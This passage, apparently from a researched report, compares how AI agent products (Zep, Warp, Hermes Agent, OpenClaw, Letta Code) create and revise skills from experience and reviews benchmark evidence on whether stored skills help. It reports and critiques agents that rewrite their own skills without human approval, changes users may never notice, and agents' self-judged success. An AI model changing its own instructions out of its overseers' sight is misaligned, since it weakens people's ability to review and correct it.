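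InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reports that Foundry can propose changes to an agent's instructions and choice of model, as well as its skills, and rank the proposals. Foundry's Insights component was generally available in November, while the optimizer was still in preview.

### Zep's skills from verified runs

Zep released a similar service in November 2026, with a stricter rule that only runs confirmed as successful can support a skill. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that Zep stores an agent's report of success separately from any confirmation of it. Confirmation can come from a tool, an authorised person or an outside system such as a set of software tests. The developer must register a tool or system before Zep accepts its results, so an agent can't make its own report count as confirmation by labelling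 it independent.

In the hotel bill example, the portal's confirmation number could serve as independent evidence that the upload worked. Zep groups an attempt with its retries, so the three failed uploads and the successful one would together count as one piece of support for the procedure. The refund agent's own claim that it handled the cancellation correctly would not count as support.

A language model called the Reflector writes a proposed skill from the confirmed runs, and another, the Curator, checks it against the evidence and the current skills. Each field of the skill has to cite recorded events. Reviewers see these citations, but the agent receives an ordinary SKILL.md file without them. A proposed skill stays out of search results until Zep admits it, either automatically or after a person reviews it, depending on the developer's settings. If a later, independently confirmed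 run uses the skill, the run's outcome raises or lowers the skill's search ranking. Codex's usage counts don't include these outcomes.

Zep can check a verdict's source but not whether the verdict is true, so a confirmation number for an illegible scan would still count as evidence. Zep also doesn't run a proposed skill before accepting it, so problems that citations and scans don't reveal may first appear in real work.

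To test the service, Chalef and colleagues had a strong model attempt a set of tasks, compiled its confirmed runs into skills, and gave the skills to three weaker models. The weaker models' pass rates on the same tasks rose by 4.5 to 18.8 points. *Zep Compiles Agent Runs Into Skills* (2026) reports that with skills from Claude Opus 5.5, the cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 58.3% of tasks on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a business benchmark, which was more than Opus 5.5 passed at its highest effort setting.

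Zep and Microsoft tested different things, so Zep's best gain isn't directly comparable to Microsoft's 19.9 points, although the two look close. Microsoft tested agents on new questions, whereas Zep's main tests gave the weaker models tasks that the stronger model had already attempted, and most of the gain came on tasks the stronger model had solved. Zep's results are relevant to a company that wants an expensive model to work out a routine job once and a cheaper one to repeat it. They offer little evidence that, for example, a skill for filing hotel bills would help with a disputed supplier invoice.

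### Warp's skills from colleagues' comments

*How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) describes how Warp, which makes a terminal and other tools for programmers, uses people's comments to improve its agents. A base skill tells an agent how to do a job, such as reviewing code. An improver skill runs on a schedule, compares the agent's work with people's responses to it, and proposes a small edit to the base skill.

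One of Warp's agents sorts problem reports about the company's open-source software. On one report, it left out the label "ready to spec", which means contributors can start planning a solution. A maintainer commented that the label was missing and explained why it belonged there. When the improver skill next ran, it used a script to collect recent reports with feedback, found the comment and drafted a change to the base skill. With this change, the agent would apply the label when a report describes a real problem, even if nobody has decided exactly what the solution should look like.

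The improver submitted this edit as a pull request, the usual way for programmers to propose a change for colleagues to review, and explained what had prompted it. The agent would follow the new instruction only after a person approved and merged the edit.

The maintainer's reason mattered as much as the correction, because a thumbs-down would have shown that something was wrong with the agent's answer but not which label it had missed or when to use it. Warp's founder, Zach Lloyd, told Segner that a few detailed comments from someone who knows the subject can be enough to improve a skill. People can also give bad advice, so Warp recommends limiting whose feedback counts and giving the agent enough context to question it.

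Segner's article, which Anthropic published about one of its customers, gives no measurements of how much the agents improved. But it recommends tracking results that people already care about, such as cost and the time it takes to merge a change.

### What counts as evidence, and who approves it

| | What supports a lesson | Check before use | Who lets it take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dreaming | Existing notes and past transcripts | Optional review by the developer | The developer, directly or through automatic updates |
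| Microsoft's Skill Optimization | Traces, with quotations and any feedback | Quality checks and a security scan, plus a test on unseen traces if the developer has set one up | The developer |
| Zep | Runs confirmed by a tool, a person or an outside system | Checks of the cited evidence, and scans | Zep's admission rules, or a person if the developer requires it |
| Warp | People's comments on the agent's work | A colleague's review of the edit | The person who merges it |

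The $33 refund shows why the choice of evidence matters. Dreaming can look for recurring mistakes, but this one caused no visible failure. If agents promise a full refund in dozens of transcripts, the model might even conclude that free cancellation is correct. The developer can make this less likely by clearly instructing the model to check answers against the refund policy.

Zep would keep an unconfirmed refund out of its evidence, so the mistake couldn't support a skill. But it would also need confirmed examples of the right refund before it could write a useful procedure to correct the agent. Warp's agent would learn only if someone noticed the missing fee and commented on it. Microsoft's system looks for weak answers even when nobody has complained, so it is better suited to mistakes that go unnoticed, provided it labels the traces correctly.

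A system that requires stronger evidence also learns from fewer sessions. An agent that drafts contracts may produce thousands of transcripts but very few independently confirmed successes. Dreaming could use all of those transcripts, up to 100 at a time, while Zep might have almost no sessions to learn from.

A person's approval helps most when that person can judge the lesson. Warp's reviewers see one small edit and the comment that prompted it, and they know what the labels mean. A developer at a retailer may be able to confirm that a skill is well written and safe to run, but may not know that the cancellation fee starts after two hours. Someone who handles refunds would also have to read the skill to check that rule.

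## Which agents create and change their own skills without being asked?

Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, two open-source agents that people run themselves, by default let the model choose which procedures to save as skills, write them, and use them later even if nobody has read them. At Warp, by contrast, a colleague has to merge a change to a skill before the agent follows it. Codex's consolidation agent can also create and use skills without review, but only for coding work, whereas Hermes and OpenClaw handle all kinds of jobs. Letta Code lets the agent edit its own memory and records every change.

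These agents differ in how much freedom they have. An agent may write a skill for a task it has just done, and may also revise existing skills unprompted. An agent with still more freedom would choose what to practise, as Voyager did in Minecraft, and so learn things nobody had asked it to do.

### What makes Hermes Agent save a skill

Nous Research, an AI lab, launched Hermes Agent in February 2026. The agent works with models from many companies and takes requests in a terminal or through messaging services such as Slack and WhatsApp. It stores short facts in memory files that are always included in the model's context, and saves longer procedures as skills in the SKILL.md format.

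Hermes's system prompt includes an instruction to record any non-trivial workflow for later use. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, this happens when the agent has worked out a procedure worth repeating, when it has hit errors and then found a way that works, or when the user has corrected its approach. The model judges for itself whether it has succeeded, according to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, a May 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI. Zep, by contrast, doesn't accept an agent's own report of success as support for a skill.

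About every ten turns, a background copy of the agent also reviews the conversation and can save or change skills. By default, neither the agent nor the copy asks the user first.

Nous Research wants skills to contain "lessons, not logs", meaning a general rule with a brief explanation and no dates, quotations or account of what went wrong. This keeps skills short, but a later agent can't tell from the skill whether a rule comes from one success or twenty. Codex's handbook entries make that easier to check because they link each lesson to a summary of the original session.

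### One expense claim in Hermes Agent

Suppose the employee with the oversized hotel bill uses Hermes. After the three failed uploads in March, the agent has found a way that works, so it saves a skill before the conversation ends:

```
---
name: expense-receipts
description: Attach receipts to claims on the expense portal.
---
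## When to Use
The user wants to file an expense claim with receipts.
```

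## Procedure
1. Check the size of each receipt.
2. If it is over 5 MB, compress a copy to under 5 MB.
3. Upload the file.

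## Pitfalls
- "Upload failed" usually means the file is too large, because
  the portal does not give a reason.

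## Verification
The portal shows a confirmation number.
```

The text is invented, but Nous Research recommends its four headings. The employee asked only for an expense claim and may not know that the skill exists.

In April, Hermes sees that a new request fits the description and loads the skill. It compresses a 12-megabyte scan to less than 1 megabyte, and the first upload succeeds. A week later, accounts returns the claim because nobody can read the total. The employee tells Hermes to check for this in future, and Hermes patches the skill:

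```
Old:  3. Upload the file.
New:  3. Make sure the date and total are legible in the copy.
      4. Upload the file.
```

If Hermes files the new copy but doesn't change the skill, the background review may still apply the correction. Either way, Hermes logs the edit, the earlier text and whether the agent, a background process or the user made the change. The employee can use the log to undo that edit and keep the others.

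When the portal raises its limit to 20 megabytes in May, the skill becomes wasteful. The uploads still succeed and the employee doesn't complain, so nothing prompts Hermes to revise the skill. An agent that learns from errors and corrections can repair a skill that fails but may never notice that a working one wastes time.

### What Hermes may rewrite or remove

The background review can rewrite any skill it learns from, including those a person wrote by hand or downloaded. Nous Research's *Curator* explains that this puts each lesson in the skill that governs the task. Pinning a skill only prevents Hermes from deleting it. To control the wording as well, users have to turn on an approval setting, which holds every change until they accept it.

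Hermes has less freedom to remove skills. About once a week, while the agent is idle, a maintenance process called the Curator archives skills that have been unused for 30 days, except those that are pinned or that a scheduled job needs. Users can restore archived skills. The Curator handles only skills that the background review created or that the user has placed under its control. Hermes treats a skill it saves during a conversation as the user's, even if the user never asked for it. The receipt skill would therefore stay in place indefinitely, but if the background review had written it, the Curator could archive it after a month without a trip.

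Nous Research has shortened the time before the Curator archives skills, which was 90 days in May. At that time, every run also included a review in which a model could merge or edit skills. That review is now off by default because it uses many tokens and makes broad changes to a user's collection. A full pass typically takes 50 to 100 model calls.

### OpenClaw's learned skills

OpenClaw writes its own skills, which it calls learned skills and keeps separate from the ones people wrote or installed. Users can also install other people's skills from ClawHub, a very large public collection that attackers can exploit. One of these skills, *self improving agent*, can search each finished session for errors and log them for review.

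OpenClaw stores facts separately from skills. It keeps the user's preferences in USER.md, lasting facts and decisions in MEMORY.md, and running observations in dated daily notes. A background process moves some of the daily notes into MEMORY.md. According to OpenClaw, a note must first pass several thresholds, including one for how often the agent has recalled it, and then a model decides whether to add it, merge it or use it to replace an older entry.

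OpenClaw doesn't save knowledge about a single codebase as a learned skill. According to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, that knowledge belongs in the project's own documents or AGENTS.md, where every agent on the project can read it. For example, a lesson about running "make schema" after changing an invoice field would go there.

OpenClaw's *Self-learning* describes an agent that can save a skill during a job or correct a learned skill that misled it. A background review also runs after ten rounds of the model's loop, once the system has been idle for 30 seconds. The reviewer gets a copy of the conversation and can use only the tool for managing skills, so it can't send messages or run commands. It can make at most one change, and most reviews make none.

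The reviewer may make a change only if it finds a user's correction, a method that worked after trial and error, or a fault in an existing learned skill. Its instructions are to ignore guesses, one-off tasks and temporary failures, so that it doesn't turn a brief portal outage, for example, into a general rule.

OpenClaw can revise and archive its learned skills without being asked, but it leaves alone skills that people wrote or installed. It archives learned skills after 30 days without use and shortens one oversized skill a day, a process it calls a diet. A model moves sections that only some jobs need into separate files and condenses the rest. A second model call then compares the old and new versions rule by rule. If the new version has lost or weakened a rule, the model gets one chance to fix it, and OpenClaw keeps the original if that fails. The comparison guards against a problem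 that Zhang, Lin and colleagues found, in which a model that kept rewriting its notes lost conditions from them.

### Letta Code's version history

Letta, a company whose founders created MemGPT, an early agent memory system, makes an agent called Letta Code. Its memory is a folder of text files tracked with git, the system programmers use to record changes to code. According to Letta's *MemFS*, users can read and edit these files directly. Git records each edit the agent makes as a separate entry in the history.

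Letta's *Context Repositories* describes a background process that periodically reviews an agent's recent conversations and saves important information without being asked, with a message explaining each change. It works on a separate copy of the files to avoid interfering with the main agent, then merges its changes automatically. Another process can reorganize the memory into 15 to 25 focused files by splitting large files and merging duplicates. It makes a backup first.

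Letta describes a command, /skill, that asks the agent to learn a skill from the current session. The user starts that process, whereas Hermes writes skills on its own initiative. Letta's agent keeps its skills in the same folder as the rest of its memory, and Git records changes to all of it. If a later edit removed the legibility check from a receipt skill, the user could easily find the change and restore the check, but nobody has to approve an edit before it takes effect.

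### Do any of them choose what to practise?

None of these features lets an agent set itself a new task to learn from. Hermes can run scheduled jobs and keep working towards a goal until a second model judges that it has succeeded, but the user sets the jobs and goals. Letta Code's background process starts from recent conversations. OpenClaw's reviewer can't repeat a task or start a new one. In September, OpenClaw allowed outside programs to test and revise draft skills in a cycle, but it did not schedule these cycles or decide when they should stop.

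Practice is much easier to allow in Minecraft than in an office, because nobody is worse off if Voyager wastes wood on a failed tool. An expenses agent that practised on the company's real portal would be filing false claims. It would need a copy of the portal, and someone to tell it whether the accounts department would have accepted each result. It would also need a basis for choosing which tasks to practise. Voyager was told to discover as many different things as possible, which suits a game but would be a poor guide to what an office needs.

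As a result, these agents' skills reflect what their users ask for. An agent that has filed only domestic claims won't use a quiet week to learn about foreign receipts, and will start only when the first one arrives.

### Who makes these agents, and who uses them

All three are programs that people install, though each has some connection to a business. Nous Research gives Hermes away and sells a subscription, Nous Portal, that supplies models and services such as web search and image generation. OpenClaw belongs to a non-profit foundation, but Microsoft has built a product called Autopilot on it, according to OpenClaw. Letta has investors and offers a hosted service that syncs an agent's memory across computers.

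The adoption figures show a lot of interest in the agents but not how many people use them. Openclaw Newsletter (2026) reported that on 29 May 2026, OpenClaw had 375,399 stars on GitHub, 78,320 copies made by other developers, and 2,411 contributors. Starring a project takes one click, and many people who do it never install the program.

That month Hermes passed OpenClaw in daily tokens used through OpenRouter, a service that connects programs to many models. This count is a better sign of actual use, but it leaves out people who run a model on their own computer or buy access directly from its developer. Some users also complain that Hermes needs more tokens than OpenClaw for the same work, which would raise its position without adding any users. Letta names four customers on its home page but doesn't say how many users it has. None of these figures measures how many of the skills in use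 were written by an agent.

### Why developers allow or withhold this freedom

Developers mainly want to save agents from working out the same procedure repeatedly. Letta aims more broadly to build agents that learn continuously and improve themselves. Requiring human approval slows this down because someone has to attend to it. In OpenClaw's optional review mode, up to 50 skill drafts can wait for a decision, and once the list is full, the agent's own reviews save nothing new.

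In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin* described the plugin as experimental and off by default, and recommended that a person approve each skill. A blog post on 3 June, *Skill Workshop*, explained that a user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill can become part of how the agent works from then on.

By August, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) had changed the default for new installations to let the agent create and change its own skills automatically, while existing users kept their settings. In September, OpenClaw said it considered this safe because the agent would edit only its own skills, the review would get no extra permissions, and the agent would read the relevant files in full and check its changes. The first two safeguards limit the damage a bad edit can do, but the third relies on the model's judgement, which is what an approval step is supposed to check. OpenClaw acknowledged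 that the agent could still make an incorrect edit, and at the time it kept no automatic backup of background changes.

According to the unofficial guide *Skill Workshop*, a test release of OpenClaw on 15 October removed the approval option and began saving the previous version of a skill before each change, so that mistakes could be undone. By late November, OpenClaw had restored a way to review drafts, but automatic changes were still the default.

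OpenClaw's advice from May recommends against automatic changes in cases such as work with sensitive procedures, skills shared across a broad team, and agents that often handle hostile web pages or email. Personal agents can't easily avoid hostile content, since people want them largely for reading email and browsing the web. OpenClaw now scans each skill and refuses to save one with a critical security problem, but a scan for dangerous text won't catch an ordinary mistake about how to file a claim.

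Nous Research leaves approval off by default but suggests it for secure environments and for small models, which may misjudge what they have learned. This matters for Hermes because some people choose it to run a small model on their own computer. D-Robotics' assistant, Moss, drafts skills on a PC and can send them to a separate device. D-Robotics' *Skill Workshop* always requires the user to confirm a skill before Moss saves or sends it, and advises reading the skill carefully if it involves commands, background services or network access.

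Undo takes less of the user's time than approval, but it works only if the user knows something has changed. OpenClaw lists background changes in its browser interface, with a button to reverse them. It doesn't announce them in messaging apps unless the user turns that on, so someone who talks to the agent only through WhatsApp could go months without learning that it has rewritten a skill.

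## Does stored experience make agents better at their work?

Hermes and OpenClaw save skills on the assumption that later jobs will go better with them. Several research groups tested similar assumptions in 2026, and the results depended heavily on who wrote the stored text and what the writer knew. Skills written by human experts usually helped a lot. Skills that agents wrote before attempting a task made no difference or lowered scores. Notes that agents took from their own earlier work raised scores in Anthropic's experiments, but Anthropic was testing its own models, in some cases with a single run.

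### What expert-written skills add

For the June 2026 version of SkillsBench, Li and colleagues collected 87 tasks, such as estimating flood risk from river data and comparing a hedge fund's official filings between quarters. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times without skills and three times with expert-written skills, for a total of 9,396 runs. Fixed automated tests graded the results.

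The agents passed 33.9% of runs without skills and 50.5% with them. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Because an agent that already does well has less room to improve, Li and colleagues also calculate a normalised gain, the share of the remaining gap that the skills closed:

*g* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

Here *p*₀ is the pass rate without skills and *p*₁ the pass rate with them. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 46.8% to 66.5%, so *g* is 0.197 / 0.532, or 37%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had the lowest scores in the test, rose from 16.0% to 20.1%, so *g* is 5%. A model may need a certain level of ability before it can use a skill. The gain also depends on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

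The largest gains came on tasks that call for a particular method or data source. On the flood task, agents without a skill improvised, for instance by setting a simple threshold, and 1.9% of runs passed. With the skill, which named the US Geological Survey's standard statistical distribution for flood frequency and gave the function calls for fitting it, 68.5% passed.

The gain of 16.6 points was measured under favourable conditions. Reviewers accepted only tasks that were much easier with a skill, and rejected any that agents could solve without procedural guidance. The skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for public skills on the same scale. The gain is therefore an estimate of what a good skill adds to a job that needs one, and an average skill would probably add much less to an average job.

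Even good skills made the agents do worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some of these skills prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. Others steered the model away from a better approach it would have chosen by itself, or towards specialised software it couldn't debug.

The five tasks with the longest skills gained only 0.7 points, while tasks with skills of standard length gained 21.5. Tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points, compared with 10.1 for tasks with four or more. But these figures compare different tasks, and complicated tasks may both have longer skills and be harder to improve.

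### When agents have to find the skill

In SkillsBench, the right skills are already in the agent's environment. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the test too easy, and that some of the skills fit their tasks too closely. For a task about counting flood days, three skills together came close to a full solution. One explained how to download water levels, another gave the exact web address of the flood thresholds, and the third contained code for counting the days.

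Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and ran 84 of the SkillsBench tasks under increasingly difficult conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 lost most of its gain from skills as the conditions became harder.

| What Claude Opus 4.6 had to work with | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Expert-written skills, with an instruction to load all of them | 55.4% |
| The same skills, with no instruction to load them | 51.2% |
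| The same skills, mixed with others from the collection | 43.5% |
| Five skills it found in the collection, with the expert-written ones included | 40.1% |
| Five skills it found in the collection, with the expert-written ones removed | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

Once the expert-written skills were removed, two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored 2.0 and 0.8 points lower than they did with no skills at all. Liu and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more easily misled by irrelevant skills. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each pass rate comes from about 250 runs, which gives a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so both these losses and Claude's remaining gain of 3.0 points could be due to chance.

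The larger drops have clearer causes. When the expert-written skills were available but optional, Claude loaded all of them in only 49% of runs, and adding other skills reduced this to 31%. Searching also caused errors, because the best search method put only about two-thirds of the right skills in its top five results. Loading a skill doesn't guarantee that it helps. Kimi loaded skills in 86% of runs when they were optional, but passed about as often as when it had to load them all.

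Agents recovered some of the loss when they first explored the task and then rewrote the skills they found to suit it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with no expert-written skills, searching for skills and adapting them raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 65.5%. The benefit was smaller when the collection contained nothing relevant.

This suggests that installing thousands of public skills would not help the expenses agent much. A skill from the accounts department that covers this portal more closely matches the conditions in which skills worked well, provided the agent opens it.

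### Skills that agents write in advance

The June version of SkillsBench also tested whether agents could write the skills instead of the experts. In one session, a "creator" agent received a task and Anthropic's skill-creator, and was told to write skills for the task but not to solve it. A "solver" agent then attempted the task in a new session with those skills, without seeing the creator's reasoning.

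| Harness and model | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Expert-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three combinations scored lower with self-written skills than with no skills, by 8.1 to 11.5 points. A few runs with self-written skills are missing from the results, but even if all of them had passed, each combination would still have scored at least about 7 points lower.

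One of the three causes Li and colleagues give is that the solver often ignored the skills. In 10 of the 12 runs they examined with Codex and Gemini CLI, it never listed, read or mentioned them.

Writing the skills also interfered with the work. In Claude Code, the creator and the solver shared a single trial. On a task to convert a 3D model to another file format, the creator made a correct file while working out what to put in the skill. It left the file in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task, and the trial ended before the solver had produced anything.

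The third cause is that a solver that did use the skills could inherit a mistake from them. For a task about calculating the mass of a scanned object, the creator wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The solver ran the script without checking it and got an answer that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the grading to accept the millimetre reading as well, which weakens this example. In a stronger example, a task about measuring vital signs by radar, the expert-written skill checked its result in several ways, while the agent-written skill had only one plausibility check, which was too loose to catch the implausible answer it produced.

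The three causes don't fully explain the result. A solver that didn't open its skills should have scored about as well as an agent with no skills. With Codex and Gemini CLI, the creator finished before the solver started, so it couldn't have used up the solver's time. Li and colleagues chose to examine runs with extreme differences between conditions, so solvers may have opened the skills more often in the other runs. That might explain the rest of the loss, but no one has checked whether they did.

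The first version of SkillsBench, from February 2026, found an average loss of only 1.3 points across five combinations. It used older models and a different method, in which the agent wrote down the procedures it expected to need and then solved the task. The June version added a handover between two sessions, which created new ways to fail, so its larger loss is partly a result of the test's design and does not show that agents became worse at writing skills. Neither version found a benefit on average.

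### A test in which the model always saw the skill

In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists*, Huang (2026) avoided the problem of unopened skills by putting the skill text directly in front of every task. A coding agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one skill for each of four kinds of work: cleaning data, querying databases, running statistical tests and writing reports. The agent could research the subject first, but nobody edited what it wrote. Nine model configurations from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then attempted 56 tasks.

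The agents passed 68.3% of the tasks without a skill and 67.5% with one. Huang also tried leaving out the worked examples, the reference notes or both. All versions, including the one with no skill, scored within 1.2 points of each other. The full skills made the model's input about four and a half times as long, which added cost for no measurable gain.

In another comparison, Huang replaced the data science skills with skills of the same length and format about setting up office supplies. The models passed 66.9% of the data tasks, almost the same as with the data science skills. Within the test's precision, the relevant advice helped no more than the irrelevant advice.

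A skill helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The version with worked examples turned 20 failures into passes and 19 passes into failures. In some of the failures, the skill's general advice conflicted with the task, and the model filled in missing values by the wrong method or used the wrong capitalisation.

This is good evidence that a model gains little from general advice that another model wrote from its training or from sources it could look up. But the models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were old by the time the study appeared in July 2026. They also had to answer in a single attempt, whereas an agent could run its code, see an error and go back to the skill. Huang didn't test any expert-written skills, so it's possible that no skill would have helped with these tasks.

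### Anthropic's tests with and without memory

The notes in Anthropic's November 2026 experiments came from the agents' earlier work. One experiment used CL-Bench, a continual learning benchmark in which the model answers questions about a database and can learn from the ones it gets wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.838 on average with memory and 0.655 without it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.833 with memory and 0.644 without it. These figures come from IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, a Chinese news report on the research.

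If 1 is a perfect score, memory closed about 53% of the gap to it for both models. Expert-written skills closed a smaller share for every combination in SkillsBench, but the two tests are too different to compare directly.

*Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports that the older Sonnet 4.6 stored untested guesses, while Opus 5 was the first model to complete the whole cycle of failing, working out why, testing the explanation and saving a rule. For example, if sales totals came out a hundred times too high, Sonnet 4.6 might note that the amounts could be in cents. Opus 5 would convert one order, compare it with a known total, and save the rule once the two matched.

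Opus 5's files also contained past answers and warnings about traps. A stored answer helps only if the same question is asked again, while a rule can help with a new one. The scores combine both effects, so they don't show how much of the gain came from knowing how to do the task.

Anthropic also varied the instructions for taking notes. 杨 reports that strong models benefited less from memory when told to record only failures, and did better when they judged for themselves what was important. One likely reason is that a record of failure leaves out the solution. After the hotel bill, an agent following this rule would note that the portal rejected the 14 MB scan three times, but not that a 3 MB copy went through.

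Older models need more guidance. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an experiment in which an older model's score rose from 0.364 to 0.641 when its instructions spelled out more of what to do. Instructions that help one model can therefore hold back its successor, so a company that changes models should retest its memory instructions.

### What Claude wrote down while playing Pokémon

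For a longer task, Anthropic had Claude models play the video game Pokémon Red, in which the player earns badges by defeating gym leaders. Each model had a folder for notes. These details come from Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian account of the research.

| After about 10,000 steps | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
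|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 10 |
| Characters of notes | nearly 1,000,000 | about 43,000 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 often made a separate file for each battle, object and character. The game kept changing, so the notes soon went out of date, and the model spent more and more time tidying them. At one point it spent 17 steps only creating and deleting files. Fable 5 wrote down information the screen would not show again, such as strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out. It didn't record its money or position, which it could read from the screen at any time.

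The comparison can't establish that fewer notes make a better player, because Fable 5 is more than a year newer than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably play better with no notes at all. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that Anthropic described only one game for each model. To isolate the effect of the notes, Anthropic would have to give Fable 5 the older model's 413 files, or none, and repeat each test several times.

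A second Pokémon experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of stored experience. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to cross a cave system from west to east. A Pokémon Center stands by the western entrance, but Claude had noted that it was on the eastern side, so whenever Claude left the building, it believed it had already crossed. It fell off the same one-way ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached the city.

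Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same folder of notes. The model compared them with the session transcript, found the mistake and corrected it. With the new note, Claude went back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

Both runs used the same model and starting notes, so the correction most likely caused the difference. But this is only one pair of runs, and Anthropic chose it as an illustration. The mistake was also unusually easy to find, because the session record showed where the building was. If an agent misjudged whether a customer liked a report, the record might not show the error.

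### A wiki made from company documents

Anthropic also used dreaming to build a wiki from about 350,000 company documents. IT之家 reported that, on a 25-question test, answers met 13% of the grading criteria with 2 sessions in the dreaming process and 48% with 128.

The wiki was more useful alongside a search tool than as a replacement for one. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* reports that Claude Opus 5 met 61% of the criteria with both and 53% with search alone. This 8-point gain is based on 25 questions and could easily change with a different set. On another task, where a search for a single document was usually enough, the wiki had no clear benefit but still took computing power to build and maintain.

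Wikis seem to help most when an answer draws on several documents. Lorica reports that on merger questions of this kind, a wiki met 87% of the criteria, compared with 73% for search alone. The way agents write to a shared store also matters. When several agents updated one table of contract terms at the same time, the table contained only 41 of the 57 required facts. A version that gave each contract its own page and quoted the terms word for word contained all 57.

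These experiments are mostly about finding and combining facts. They suggest that an agent could learn a company's expense policy from scattered documents, but offer little evidence that it would get better at filing claims.

### Having the right rule but not seeing it

The Continual-ARC benchmark tests whether agents improve through experience by repeating earlier puzzles. According to Lorica, one agent framework had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle. But the framework chose six memory entries to show the model before it had access to the task, and those entries included the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when a puzzle with a stored rule returned.

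Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with public skills, but here the agent had written the entries itself. Showing the model every rule would avoid the problem in a small store but would fill the context window in a large one. 杨 also notes that too much preloaded memory makes a model worse at following instructions. Lorica recommends a short index that points to detailed records, which is how Claude Code arranges its notes.

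Even when the agent sees the right rule, it may only be getting better at puzzles it has met before. Lorica describes a different approach to unfamiliar puzzles, in which researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model with guidance from a stronger one. When two users shared the same learner, its success rate on new puzzles rose from about 18% to 62%, though some of that gain came from learning to use the agent framework. Still, remembering solutions is different from becoming more capable, and a benchmark with recurring tasks can make the two hard to tell apart.

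### Does it matter whether the agent checked the lesson?

The disappointing results for agent-written skills and the good results for memory may both be right. In SkillsBench and in Huang's study, a model wrote the instructions before anyone had attempted the task. In CL-Bench, models wrote them after seeing what went wrong, and the stronger models tested rules before saving them.

The expenses agent shows why this could matter. If asked to write a skill before it had used the portal, it might advise scanning receipts clearly, saving them as PDFs and retrying failed uploads. That advice is sensible, but it wouldn't get a 14-megabyte hotel bill past a 5-megabyte limit. After the March claim, the agent knows about the limit and has a method that worked.

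Several results fit this explanation. The best support comes from ACE. On one financial benchmark, its notes helped when the agent had correct answers to learn from and hurt when it had none, with the same model in both cases. Memento-Skills also improved its skills by revising them after a judge marked each answer. Huang cites SkillLearnBench, a benchmark in which methods that keep learning skills beat having no skills, although no method was best for every task and model.

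One odd case in SkillsBench also supports this. On a task about stopping a web page from shifting as it loads, Claude Code passed every time with its own skill and never with the expert-written one. The creator of the successful skill had inspected the page and listed the exact components at fault, along with the labels the grading program would look for. Li and colleagues rightly treat this as leakage, since the file gave the answers for one page and would be little use on another. But the case shows that a model can write helpful instructions once it has details it couldn't have guessed.

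Checked experience is not enough on its own, however. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that even lessons drawn from correct solutions can get worse when a model keeps rewriting them. A lesson can also become false after the agent saves it. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a study in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

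Experience isn't always necessary, either. The expert-written skills in SkillsBench helped agents that had never tried the tasks. The useful texts may all have given the model correct information that it didn't know or wouldn't have thought to apply. In the first version of SkillsBench, expert-written skills added 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering, where models already know most of the usual procedures. On this view, experience is valuable because it is one of the few ways an agent can learn such things without a person's help, and checking helps by removing the errors.

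The studies also differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern:

- **Repetition.** CL-Bench and Continual-ARC let an agent return to familiar material, which gives memory more chances to help. In SkillsBench, the agent wrote a new skill for each task.
- **The model.** Huang used older models, while Anthropic's best results came from its newest ones. The contrast between Sonnet 4.6's guesses and Opus 5's tested rules is also a contrast between a weaker model and a stronger one.
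- **Delivery.** Many of the solvers in SkillsBench never opened their skills, so their scores can't show whether the skills were any good.
- **Who ran the test.** Anthropic, Microsoft, Zep and Harvey all reported on products they sell or use, and a company has little reason to publish an experiment in which its memory feature made no difference. The three studies of skills came from outside the companies whose models they tested.

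A direct test would have one model write a skill for the same kind of task at three points: before any attempt, after an attempt whose result it never learned, and after seeing how a program scored its attempt. New sessions would then try new tasks with one of these versions always in the context window. Other sessions would get no skill, or an unrelated text of the same length. If the explanation is right, only the third version should clearly beat having no skill. None of these studies made that comparison.

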